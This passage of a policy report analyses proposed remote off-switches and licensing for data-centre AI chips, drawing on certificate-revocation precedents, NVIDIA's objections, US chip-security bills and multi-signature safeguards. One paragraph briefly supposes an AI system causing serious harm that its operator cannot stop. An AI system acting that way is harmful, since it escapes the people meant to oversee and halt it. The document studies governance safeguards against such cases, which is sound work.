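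Trustico's chief executive then e-mailed about 23,000 of the customers' private keys to DigiCert. Sending the keys by e-mail itself compromised them, so the 24-hour rule applied and DigiCert revoked the matching certificates. Trustico had the keys because it had generated them for customers on its website and kept copies. It said it was protecting customers from certificates that browsers would soon reject.

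DigiCert was right to revoke the certificates, since nobody could trust their keys any longer. Trustico, whatever its motive, abused the process by exposing its customers' keys to get the revocation that DigiCert had refused. The customers had about a day to replace their certificates.

A chip authority could create the same opportunity for abuse if it promised to ban any chip whose identity key had leaked. A resentful engineer who managed to extract keys from an employer's chips could get those chips banned by publishing the keys. The authority could investigate before banning the chips, but that would give a real thief more time to use the stolen keys.

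### Court orders and sanctions

A court order delayed a revocation in the DigiCert case of 2024, but an earlier order led Comodo to revoke Sci-Hub's certificates in May 2018. Sci-Hub is a website that offers millions of research papers without the publishers' permission. The American Chemical Society, which publishes scientific journals, had won a copyright case against it in Virginia, in which Sci-Hub didn't defend itself. The court's order also covered companies that helped the site operate, and Comodo cited it when revoking the certificates.

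Revoking Sci-Hub's certificates was lawful, but it had little to do with what certificates are for. Nobody had stolen the site's keys, and the certificates identified it correctly, so revoking them didn't protect visitors from an impostor. If anything, it made reading less private, because without encryption an internet provider can see which papers a visitor opens. Sci-Hub kept operating for years afterward.

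After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments sanctioned its largest banks, and some Western certificate authorities stopped serving them. VTB, Promsvyazbank and the Russian central bank were among those that lost certificates. Customers could then see security warnings on their bank's genuine website.

Russia's digital ministry responded in March by setting up its own CA, which gave Russian organisations free certificates. The Russian browsers Yandex Browser and Atom accepted them, but Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge did not, so their users had to install the Russian root certificate themselves. The Russian state could then use the root to impersonate foreign e-mail services and read the messages of anyone who had installed it.

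The CAs were obeying the law, and the banks were the intended targets, but the sanctions also gave the Russian government a respectable reason to ask its citizens to install something that could help it spy on them.

### Apple and Facebook

Apple's dispute with Facebook is a closer precedent for chips, because the people holding the devices wanted the software to keep running. Apple issues certificates that let companies sign apps for their own employees' iPhones and distribute them outside the App Store. Facebook used its certificate to sign Facebook Research, an app for people outside the company. Facebook paid these volunteers, some of them teenagers, up to $20 a month to let the app monitor almost everything they did on their phones.

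TechCrunch, a technology news site, described the app on 29 January 2019, and Apple revoked the certificate the next day. Facebook had used the same certificate for its internal apps, so employees could no longer open test versions of Instagram and Messenger, or the apps for the company's buses and lunch menus. Apple restored Facebook's access a day later. It also briefly revoked Google's certificate over a similar app.

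Facebook had broken its contract with Apple, so Apple was entitled to enforce it. The revocation took effect quickly because Apple ran the certificate authority and designed the phones, which refuse apps Apple hasn't approved. Comodo and the CAs that dropped the Russian banks had no such control over browsers.

Apple objected to one app but disabled dozens of unrelated ones because one certificate covered them all. A chip authority that licensed owners instead of individual chips could similarly stop every data centre a company owned because of a violation in one of them.

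### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, NVIDIA denied that its chips had kill switches and argued that they never should, because hackers and hostile governments would try to take control of the switches. It called such a switch a single point of failure and "a permanent flaw beyond user control".

Spreading the check over thousands of circuits, as Petrie proposes, protects against an owner who tampers with a chip but not against someone who controls the authority, as the DigiNotar intruder did.

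NVIDIA also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Some American dealers do use a similar device, which stops the car from starting if the buyer misses payments. In 2010, a man who had lost his job at a dealership in Austin, Texas, used a former colleague's login to disable more than 100 customers' cars.

NVIDIA's historical example is weaker. The Clipper Chip was a 1993 US government design for encrypting telephone calls that let officials decrypt them with stored keys. NVIDIA emphasises that researchers found flaws in it, but the best-known one, described by the cryptographer Matt Blaze in 1994, helped users escape the government's control. To decrypt a call, officials needed a data field that the chip attached to it, and only a 16-bit checksum protected that field. With about 65,000 attempts on average, a user could find a fake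 field that passed the check, and so keep the encryption while shutting officials out. The equivalent for an AI chip would be a shutdown command that fails. Clipper is good evidence that such systems are hard to design, but it doesn't show that outsiders would seize control of them.

Some of the dangers NVIDIA lists don't apply to the main proposals. It mentions medical scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles, but the CNAS plan covers only high-performance chips for data centres. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the question, and already uses licences to restrict some of its own software.

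Nvidia's position on monitoring has since changed. In 2025 it defended optional software that customers controlled. On 30 November 2026 it announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The tool can track chips for US government audits, but it isn't an off-switch.

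### China and the H20

NVIDIA was writing for a Chinese audience as well as an American one. On 31 July 2025, a few days before NVIDIA published its objections, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "backdoor". NVIDIA had designed the H20 for China, reducing its performance to comply with US export rules. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and claimed that American experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

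The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. But a buyer can't easily prove that a chip with billions of transistors has no hidden function, so an American proposal to add one made the suspicion plausible. Over the next few weeks, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

Beijing had reasons besides security to discourage H20 purchases. It wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and the H20 was a deliberately weakened product. The security concern may have been sincere, convenient or both, so this early case isn't clear proof that buyers would reject chips with an off-switch.

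### What Congress has proposed

The American bill most relevant to this dispute is the Chip Security Act, which is about finding smuggled chips, not stopping them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, the bill's sponsor, Republican congressman Bill Huizenga, announced in *UNANIMOUS*. On 28 June 2026, Huizenga proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

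Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have to require exporters of data-centre AI chips to use a reliable method of checking whether the chips had gone to a forbidden country. The method could be regular inspections, statements from a trusted company that it still had all its chips, a location check in which a server contacts the chip, or another method the department accepts.

| Time after the bill becomes law | What the Commerce Department would have to do |
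|---|---|
| 210 days | Tell Congress which methods it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish draft rules |
| 1 year | Issue final rules and require a method for exported chips |
| 2 years, then annually for three more years | Assess whether to strengthen the methods |

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticised the March version of the Act for allowing too much time and for requiring only "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move smuggled chips out beforehand. The June version kept the word "periodic" and tied the requirement to the department's own recommendations, whereas the March version had called for checks "to the maximum extent practicable".

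Under a clause in the June text, the department has no duty to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) The clause does not expressly forbid the department to require one, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. The later assessments would also have to cover ways of preventing "unauthorized use" of chips, and the department could make stronger methods compulsory within two years of an assessment. An operating licence prevents unauthorised use, so a future official might try to introduce one this way. A chip maker could argue in court that Congress had plainly not meant to authorise it.

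The bill could make an off-switch easier to build later, whatever its sponsors intend. The department could keep a record of the location and current user of every exported data-centre AI chip. CNAS wanted a similar record for its licensing scheme.

None of this was law on 5 December 2026. The House had passed its defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the final version. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that no further approvals were needed after Scott's and that congressional leaders might release the text within days. The final wording on kill switches could therefore differ from Huizenga's.

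Scott gave his approval shortly before a hearing on export controls, where senators from both parties questioned NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, concerns AI models, not chips. A company can usually shut down a model it runs itself by ending the program, which requires no special hardware.

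### The case for having the power

Supporters of an off-switch argue that location checks don't go far enough. If a check showed that 10,000 chips had disappeared from a data centre in Malaysia, officials could fine the seller and refuse to supply the buyer again, but the chips would keep working for whoever had them. If the chips needed a new licence every week, they would soon be useless to a smuggler, and fewer people would bother to smuggle them.

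The switch might also benefit honest buyers. A government that can't control a chip after selling it may refuse to sell it to any country where smuggling is likely, and a buyer there might prefer a chip with an off-switch to no chip. The June text reflects this argument for security mechanisms in general, since it would require the Commerce Department to tell Congress whether chips that have them could go to more countries.

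Another case is an emergency in which an AI system is causing serious harm and the company running it can't or won't stop it. Local police could cut the power, but a foreign government might refuse to send them.

Supporters can add that Washington already has great power over chip buyers, because it can ban future sales and forbid American companies to provide repairs or software updates. But a country hit by an export ban keeps the chips it has bought, which gives it time to find replacements. With an off-switch, Washington could also disable within days the chips that the country already depends on. That makes the threat more useful to Washington and harder for a buyer to accept.

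### Would buyers go elsewhere?

NVIDIA warned that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". Many critics expect even allies to refuse chips that Washington could disable during a dispute over trade or territory. Foreign buyers would have particular reason to complain about the June text, because its requirements wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States.

Allies have not always acted on such fears. In March 2025, a rumour spread that the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighter jets it sells. The Pentagon denied that the jets had a kill switch, but the chairman of the Danish parliament's defence committee said he regretted Denmark's purchase. At the time, President Trump was demanding Greenland, a Danish territory. Denmark still ordered 16 more F-35s that October.

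The International Criminal Court, by contrast, decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source German product. Its chief prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft e-mail earlier that year, after the United States imposed sanctions on him, though Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. Office software is much easier to replace than a stealth fighter. The most advanced AI chips are currently closer to the fighter in how hard they are to replace, so allies would probably complain but keep buying them.

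The Russian certificates are a better test of the prediction, because many organisations faced the same choice at once, and it was partly right. Banks that lost their certificates found another supplier, and the state created one within weeks. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, announced in September 2022 that it would move its websites to the state's certificates. But most Russian websites were not under sanctions and could still get certificates abroad, including free ones from Let's Encrypt. They generally stayed with foreign CAs, even after seeing banks lose their certificates. The state's certificates caused trouble in the most popular browsers, and avoiding that trouble seems to have mattered more than the risk of being cut off.

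If chip buyers behaved the same way, few would leave because of a switch that Washington had never used against them. Using it on one country would drive that country away, and perhaps others that expected to be next.

Replacing chips is also far harder than replacing certificates. A government can start a CA with a few servers and some guarded keys, but competitive AI chips require advanced factories and machines that only a few companies can make. One of the bills attached to the defence package would restrict sales of those machines to China. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's angry response in July.

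In the long run, the comparison is less reassuring for Washington. Russia's CA is still of limited use because foreign browser makers don't trust it, and Russia can't force them to. But a Chinese AI chip doesn't need anyone's approval to run. Once a country can buy enough good chips from another supplier, it can stop depending on American ones without persuading the rest of the world to do anything.

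China may reach that point whether or not American chips have an off-switch. Faisal reports that another of the attached bills would ban sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and that NVIDIA has told investors to expect no revenue there. A switch could hardly cost NVIDIA sales that the law already forbids. It would instead put at risk sales to Europe, the Gulf states and the rest of Asia, where customers can still choose American chips and might one day have a Chinese alternative.

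Huizenga's June text provides for that possibility by requiring the Commerce Department to assess every year how well foreign chips compete with American ones. The department could waive the security requirements if they put too great a burden on American companies and conflicted with national security, and if other export powers had failed to deal with the spread of foreign chips. A waiver wouldn't necessarily bring back buyers who had already found another supplier.

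## Which safeguards would make a chip off-switch safer, and what do they cost?

Dividing the power to sign licences among several authorities would protect chips better than trusting one. The size of the benefit depends on how many signatures each licence needs, because requiring more makes licences harder to forge but renewals easier to block. Separate keys, public logs and appeals also have drawbacks. No working chip off-switch exists yet, so nobody has tested any of these safeguards on one.

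### Requiring several signatures

Suppose *n* authorities each hold a signing key, and a chip accepts a licence only if at least *k* of them have signed it. To forge a licence, a thief has to steal *k* keys. A renewal fails if *n − k + 1* authorities refuse or are unavailable, because only *k − 1* are left to sign. If *n* is fixed, raising *k* by one means a thief has to steal one more key, but it also means that one fewer refusal or outage is enough to block a renewal.

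Suppose that each of five authorities is unreachable 1% of the time, that an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each one while the chips are in use, and that these failures are independent. Under a three-of-five rule, there are ten ways to choose three authorities, so the chance that the attacker gets exactly three keys is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. Adding the chances of four or five gives 0.12%. Signing fails when at least three authorities are unreachable, and the same calculation with 1% instead of 5% gives a 0.001% chance of that at any given moment.

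| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Authorities that can block a renewal | Chance of a blocked renewal | Chance of forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single authority | 1 | 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.00000001% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.000005% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.001% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.9% | 0.00003% |

The three rules in the middle do better than a single authority on both counts. The two extremes each do worse on one, but both have supporters. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a system in which the chips for a frontier training run start working only after every party has approved the run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough,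 so a chip could be disabled only if all of them agreed. This would protect owners from political abuse, but it would also let an owner who deserved to be stopped keep operating with a licence from one friendly state.

Adding authorities can reduce both risks. If five of nine authorities had to sign, the chance of forgery would be about 0.003%, as with four of five, but the chance of a blocked renewal would fall to about one in 80 million. But each authority would have to run its own signing service. At the heaviest load calculated earlier, one service needed about 175 hardware security modules, so nine would need almost 1,600. The governments involved could afford that, but finding nine really independent authorities would be harder.

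*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a short, simple program for checking signatures on firmware updates, which would also work for licences. It goes through the attached signatures, skips any from an unknown signer or a signer it has already counted, and accepts the file when it reaches *k* valid ones. Petrie's security blocks would need room for more public keys and time to check more signatures. Alternatively, the authorities could each hold a share of one key and jointly compute an ordinary signature. This would leave the blocks unchanged, but the authorities would have to exchange messages for every licence.

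To defend against key theft, Petrie recommends requiring signatures from several parties, but leaves the details to future work. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) proposes chips that enforce rules signed by several parties, and expresses hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still knew of no prototype of multiparty control over training runs, and listed how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open question.

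### Authorities that fail together

The figures in the table hold only if the authorities fail independently. Suppose all five use the same model of hardware security module, and there is a 1% chance that it has a flaw that lets an attacker sign with all their keys. The chance of forgery under the three-of-five rule then rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Requiring four signatures instead of three lowers it only to 1.0%, because an attacker who exploits the shared flaw can produce all five. eMudhra's eight weak keys came from one faulty script, so requiring signatures from all eight would have added almost no security.

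A shared cloud provider could also take every authority offline, and five agencies of one government might all receive the same improper order. The authorities therefore need to use different suppliers and software and belong to different governments. This requires building and auditing more systems, which raises the chance that at least one has a flaw, but a single flaw would no longer affect every authority.

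The 1% figure also covers only accidents. An attacker who has compromised an authority can make it refuse renewals as well as sign forged ones. Under the four-of-five rule, an attacker who controls two authorities could block every chip. The chance that an attacker controls at least two is 2.3%, compared with a 0.1% chance of an accidental blockage. Under the three-of-five rule, the attacker would need at least three, and the chance of that is 0.12%. A week-long licence would keep a chip running through most accidental outages, but a deliberate refusal could outlast the licence by continuing until the authorities regain control. If wrongful stops are the main worry, three of five is the better choice.

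### Who can veto a stop?

If every licence a chip runs on needs signatures from four of five authorities, any two authorities can stop the chip by refusing to sign. If the chip instead runs until it receives a stop order signed by four of the five, any two can block the order. A thief with four of the signing keys could keep banned chips running under the licence rule, but could stop everybody's chips under the stop-order rule.

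An owner can block a stop order no matter how many signatures it has. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which Petrie co-wrote, therefore considers an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch. The authorities could avoid being blocked by sending the stop order to their own licensing servers, which would renew licences automatically until three of the five authorities signed an order to stop. If licences also needed three signatures, the two authorities that disagreed with the order couldn't keep the chip running by themselves.

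States would bargain hard over the threshold. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that each major state would want a veto over new rules for the chips. Otherwise, the other states could agree on a rule that slowed a type of chip or AI model used mainly by that state. States could have different numbers of votes, but if a rule needed seven votes out of ten, any state with four could still block it.

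The paper proposes making the existing rules easier to extend than to replace. All the approving states would have to sign a new set of rules, which might last three months, but a majority of them, or even one, could extend the existing set. Without such extensions, a state that had secretly learned to unlock its own chips could shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign the next set.

If one state could extend the rules alone, it could cheat in a different way, by publicly signing stricter rules and secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centres. Chips could attest to which rules they were running, but the state could claim that any missing chips had been lost in transit. Keeping the approvers' keys in hardware that numbers every signature and refuses to sign two conflicting versions of the rules would address the problem more directly, but this still needs research.

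### When the key-holders can't meet

The internet already has a key under shared control. Since 2010, a chain of signatures has let computers check that answers from the domain name system, the internet's address book, are genuine. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, manages the root key at the top of that chain. About every three months, staff and outside representatives meet at a secure site and use the key to sign what the system will need for the next quarter, so a short delay does no harm.

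In February 2020, a fault blocked access to one of the safes at the California site. *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) announced that the ceremony was postponed and mentioned a complete replica site in Virginia as a possible alternative. According to The Register (2020), a locksmith spent two working days drilling out the lock, and ICANN was ready to start about three days late.

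The pandemic caused a more serious problem two months later, because the outside representatives couldn't safely travel. Domain Incite (2020) explained that if nobody had used the key, computers that checked the signatures would have begun rejecting answers in July. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four representatives sent their safe-deposit keys to ICANN's staff, who acted for them. The staff signed for nine months ahead instead of three.

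ICANN kept the system working by temporarily giving up some of its protection. Its staff held keys that outsiders were supposed to hold, and the new signatures covered three times the usual period. The outsiders trusted the staff enough to allow this. Rival governments sharing control of AI chips might not trust each other that much, especially during a war. Machines could sign their routine licences without a meeting, but people might still have to meet to repair the machines or restore a key from backup.

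Longer licences would give them more time but make stops slower. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that very frequent renewals are a burden for isolated data centres, and suggests delivering licences through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, so that secrets couldn't leave by the same route. The diode would suit only one of Petrie's designs, the variant with predictable nonces.

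### Spare keys and separate keys

ICANN also prepares a spare root key well in advance. IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root key, shows in *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* that the current key appeared in the system in January 2025 but didn't replace the old one until 11 October 2026. This gave software makers time to distribute the new key. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), ICANN completed the switch on schedule but received reports that some systems were affected. The only previous replacement was due in October 2017 but slipped to 2018. Verisign (2026) recalls that the data about which systems had the new key was full of contradictions.

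A chip maker could similarly wire a second public key into each block and have the authority keep the matching private key offline. If someone destroyed the main private key, the authority could go on licensing with the spare. But a thief would need only one of the private keys, because the chip would accept either. If each had an independent 5% chance of theft, the chance of at least one being stolen would be almost 10%, though an unused key in a vault should be safer than one in constant use. A spare also wouldn't undo a theft, because the blocks would still accept the stolen key.

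Petrie proposes two alternatives: backup copies of the main key and, for network failures, licences delivered by hand. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include offline licensing in their plan for a global pause on large training runs, but acknowledge that some of the hardware mechanisms aren't ready to use.

Petrie's other suggestion, a different key for each batch of chips, limits the damage from a single theft. With one key and a 5% chance of theft, the authority has a 5% chance of losing control of every chip. With 20 batches, each with its own key and an independent 5% chance of theft, it has a 64% chance of losing at least one batch but only a 0.3% chance of losing a quarter of the chips or more. The average loss is 5% of the chips either way, but separate keys are probably better because the authority could still stop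 most chips after a theft.

Even one batch might be enough for a determined thief, though. A twentieth of 15 million chips is 750,000, several times the 100,000 or so that a frontier developer typically trains on. The thief would need chips from the right batch, which would be easy to get if the manufacturer had filled a whole data centre from it. If every delivery mixed 20 batches, one stolen key would unlock only a twentieth of any data centre. But if somebody destroyed a key, every data centre would lose a twentieth of its chips, whereas without mixing most would lose none and a few would lose all of them. Mixing still seems better, because an operator can work around losing a twentieth of its chips but not all of them.

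### A minimum that nobody can take away

Slowing a chip instead of disabling it reduces the harm from a wrongful order, but Ma and Forzani have tested their controls only in simulation. An authority that can slow a chip by 80% might also be able to slow it by 99.9%. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore considers a permanent minimum, which it compares to a bill of rights. The chip would always allow certain work, even if nobody renewed its licence.

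The minimum could cover any computation on a small, poorly connected group of chips, on the reasoning that criminals could get that much computing power anyway. It could also cover programs that the authorities had permanently approved, such as a well-tested AI model. A hospital could then keep its scheduling system running after its supplier lost its licence. Exempting small groups would be safer than exempting 5,000 chips in a large cluster, because the owner couldn't combine the groups for a banned training run as long as the limit on their connections held.

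That limit may not be enough for long. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds. Frontier models are much larger, but better training methods could let an owner do more with many small groups.

Mistakes in the minimum would also be very hard to correct. A minimum the authorities could change at will wouldn't protect owners, but if they couldn't change it, an owner who found a loophole could refuse the fix. An approved model might also turn out to be dangerous years later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that the level is hard to choose, because a generous minimum would weaken the off-switch and a very low one would hardly differ from a shutdown. Early versions of the hardware probably couldn't support such a minimum at all.

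### A public log of orders

The web's best-tested safeguard against secret abuse is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that Google started. It works as follows:

1. A CA sends each new certificate to a log. The log returns a signed, timestamped promise to add the certificate within a fixed period.
2. The website shows this promise to visitors. The main browsers reject a certificate that comes without one.
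3. The log computes a hash of each certificate, a short value that changes if anyone alters the certificate. It combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left at the top, which it signs.
4. Anyone can ask for proof that a certificate is in the log. For a log of a million certificates, the proof is only 20 hashes long. Another short proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.
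5. Website owners and researchers watch the logs for certificates that nobody should have issued.

Logging can reveal a false certificate soon after a CA issues it, but somebody still has to notice it and get it revoked. If browsers had required logging in 2011, the DigiNotar intruder would have had to publish the false Google certificate in a log before using it, and Google could have found it there. A dishonest log operator might show different people different versions of the log, but they could discover this by comparing the top hashes.

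Szalachowski and colleagues built and tested a system that also logs revocations. It prevents a CA from secretly giving two people different revocation lists. They also explain that a log sorted by content instead of date can efficiently prove that an entry is absent.

A chip could similarly require proof that a stop order had been logged before obeying it. Nobody could then stop a company's chips in secret, and the log would show whose keys had signed the order. But an authority that uses licences stops a chip by not renewing its licence, which leaves nothing to record. The log would have to include every licence, so that a missing renewal could be noticed. With 15 million chips, two renewals a day for each and one entry per renewal, the log would grow by about 11 billion entries a year. A proof of logging would still need only 34 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

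Logging every licence would also help against failed stops. Otherwise, a thief with a stolen key could license banned chips undetected for years. If chips rejected unlogged licences, the thief would have to publish every forgery in the log, and the authority would see licences it had never issued. A state could also use the log to show its rivals that it had not licensed a particular chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls for authorities to be able to prove this but leaves the method open, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says proof would probably require evidence from every device that holds the signing key.

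But the log would become another service that has to work. If the authority and the log were each unreachable 1% of the time, independently, renewals would fail about 2% of the time. Accepting proof from any one of several logs would prevent most of the added failures, but a thief would then need help from only one dishonest log operator. Each security block would also need extra circuits to check the proof.

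A public log of licences could show competitors how much computing each company does. The log could contain only hashes that the chip's owner and the authorities could recognise, but then outsiders couldn't tell which company had lost its licences unless the owner told them. Publishing a stop order in advance would warn its target, so the order's hash could be published at once and its text after the chips had stopped.

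### A chance to appeal first

A log can expose a wrongful stop but can't undo it. An appeal could prevent one, for instance when a competitor has used forged shipping papers to make a company's chips look smuggled. Petrie leaves how authorities should decide outside the scope of the off-switch design. Without an agreed procedure, a judge may hear only one side, as happened in the Alegeus case. A permanent tribunal with technical staff could hear both sides and would have to decide by a fixed date.

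If owners had ten days to appeal before a refusal took effect, an innocent owner who won would lose no computing time. But a company three months from finishing an illegal training run could do a ninth of the remaining work in that time. If the chips ran at one-fifth speed during the appeal, the illegal run would advance by only two days' work, but an innocent owner would lose eight days of computing time. The authorities could agree to pay for that loss, which would also give them a reason to check their evidence before acting.

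The tribunal would need a way to enforce its decision, since authorities that had refused to sign a licence might ignore it. A tribunal key that could license chips by itself would be a new target for thieves. A safer design would require signatures from four of the five authorities for a full-speed licence and three for a one-fifth-speed licence, and let the tribunal's signature replace one missing signature on a full-speed licence. A thief who stole only the tribunal's key then couldn't run any chips. Any two authorities could slow a chip by refusing to sign, and any three could stop it. If the owner of a slowed chip won an appeal, the tribunal and the three authorities still willing to sign could restore full speed.

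This arrangement would work in an emergency only if licences were short-lived, because a chip would run at full speed until its current licence expired. An attacker who controlled two authorities could also slow every chip at once. The tribunal would then face appeals from every owner on the same day.
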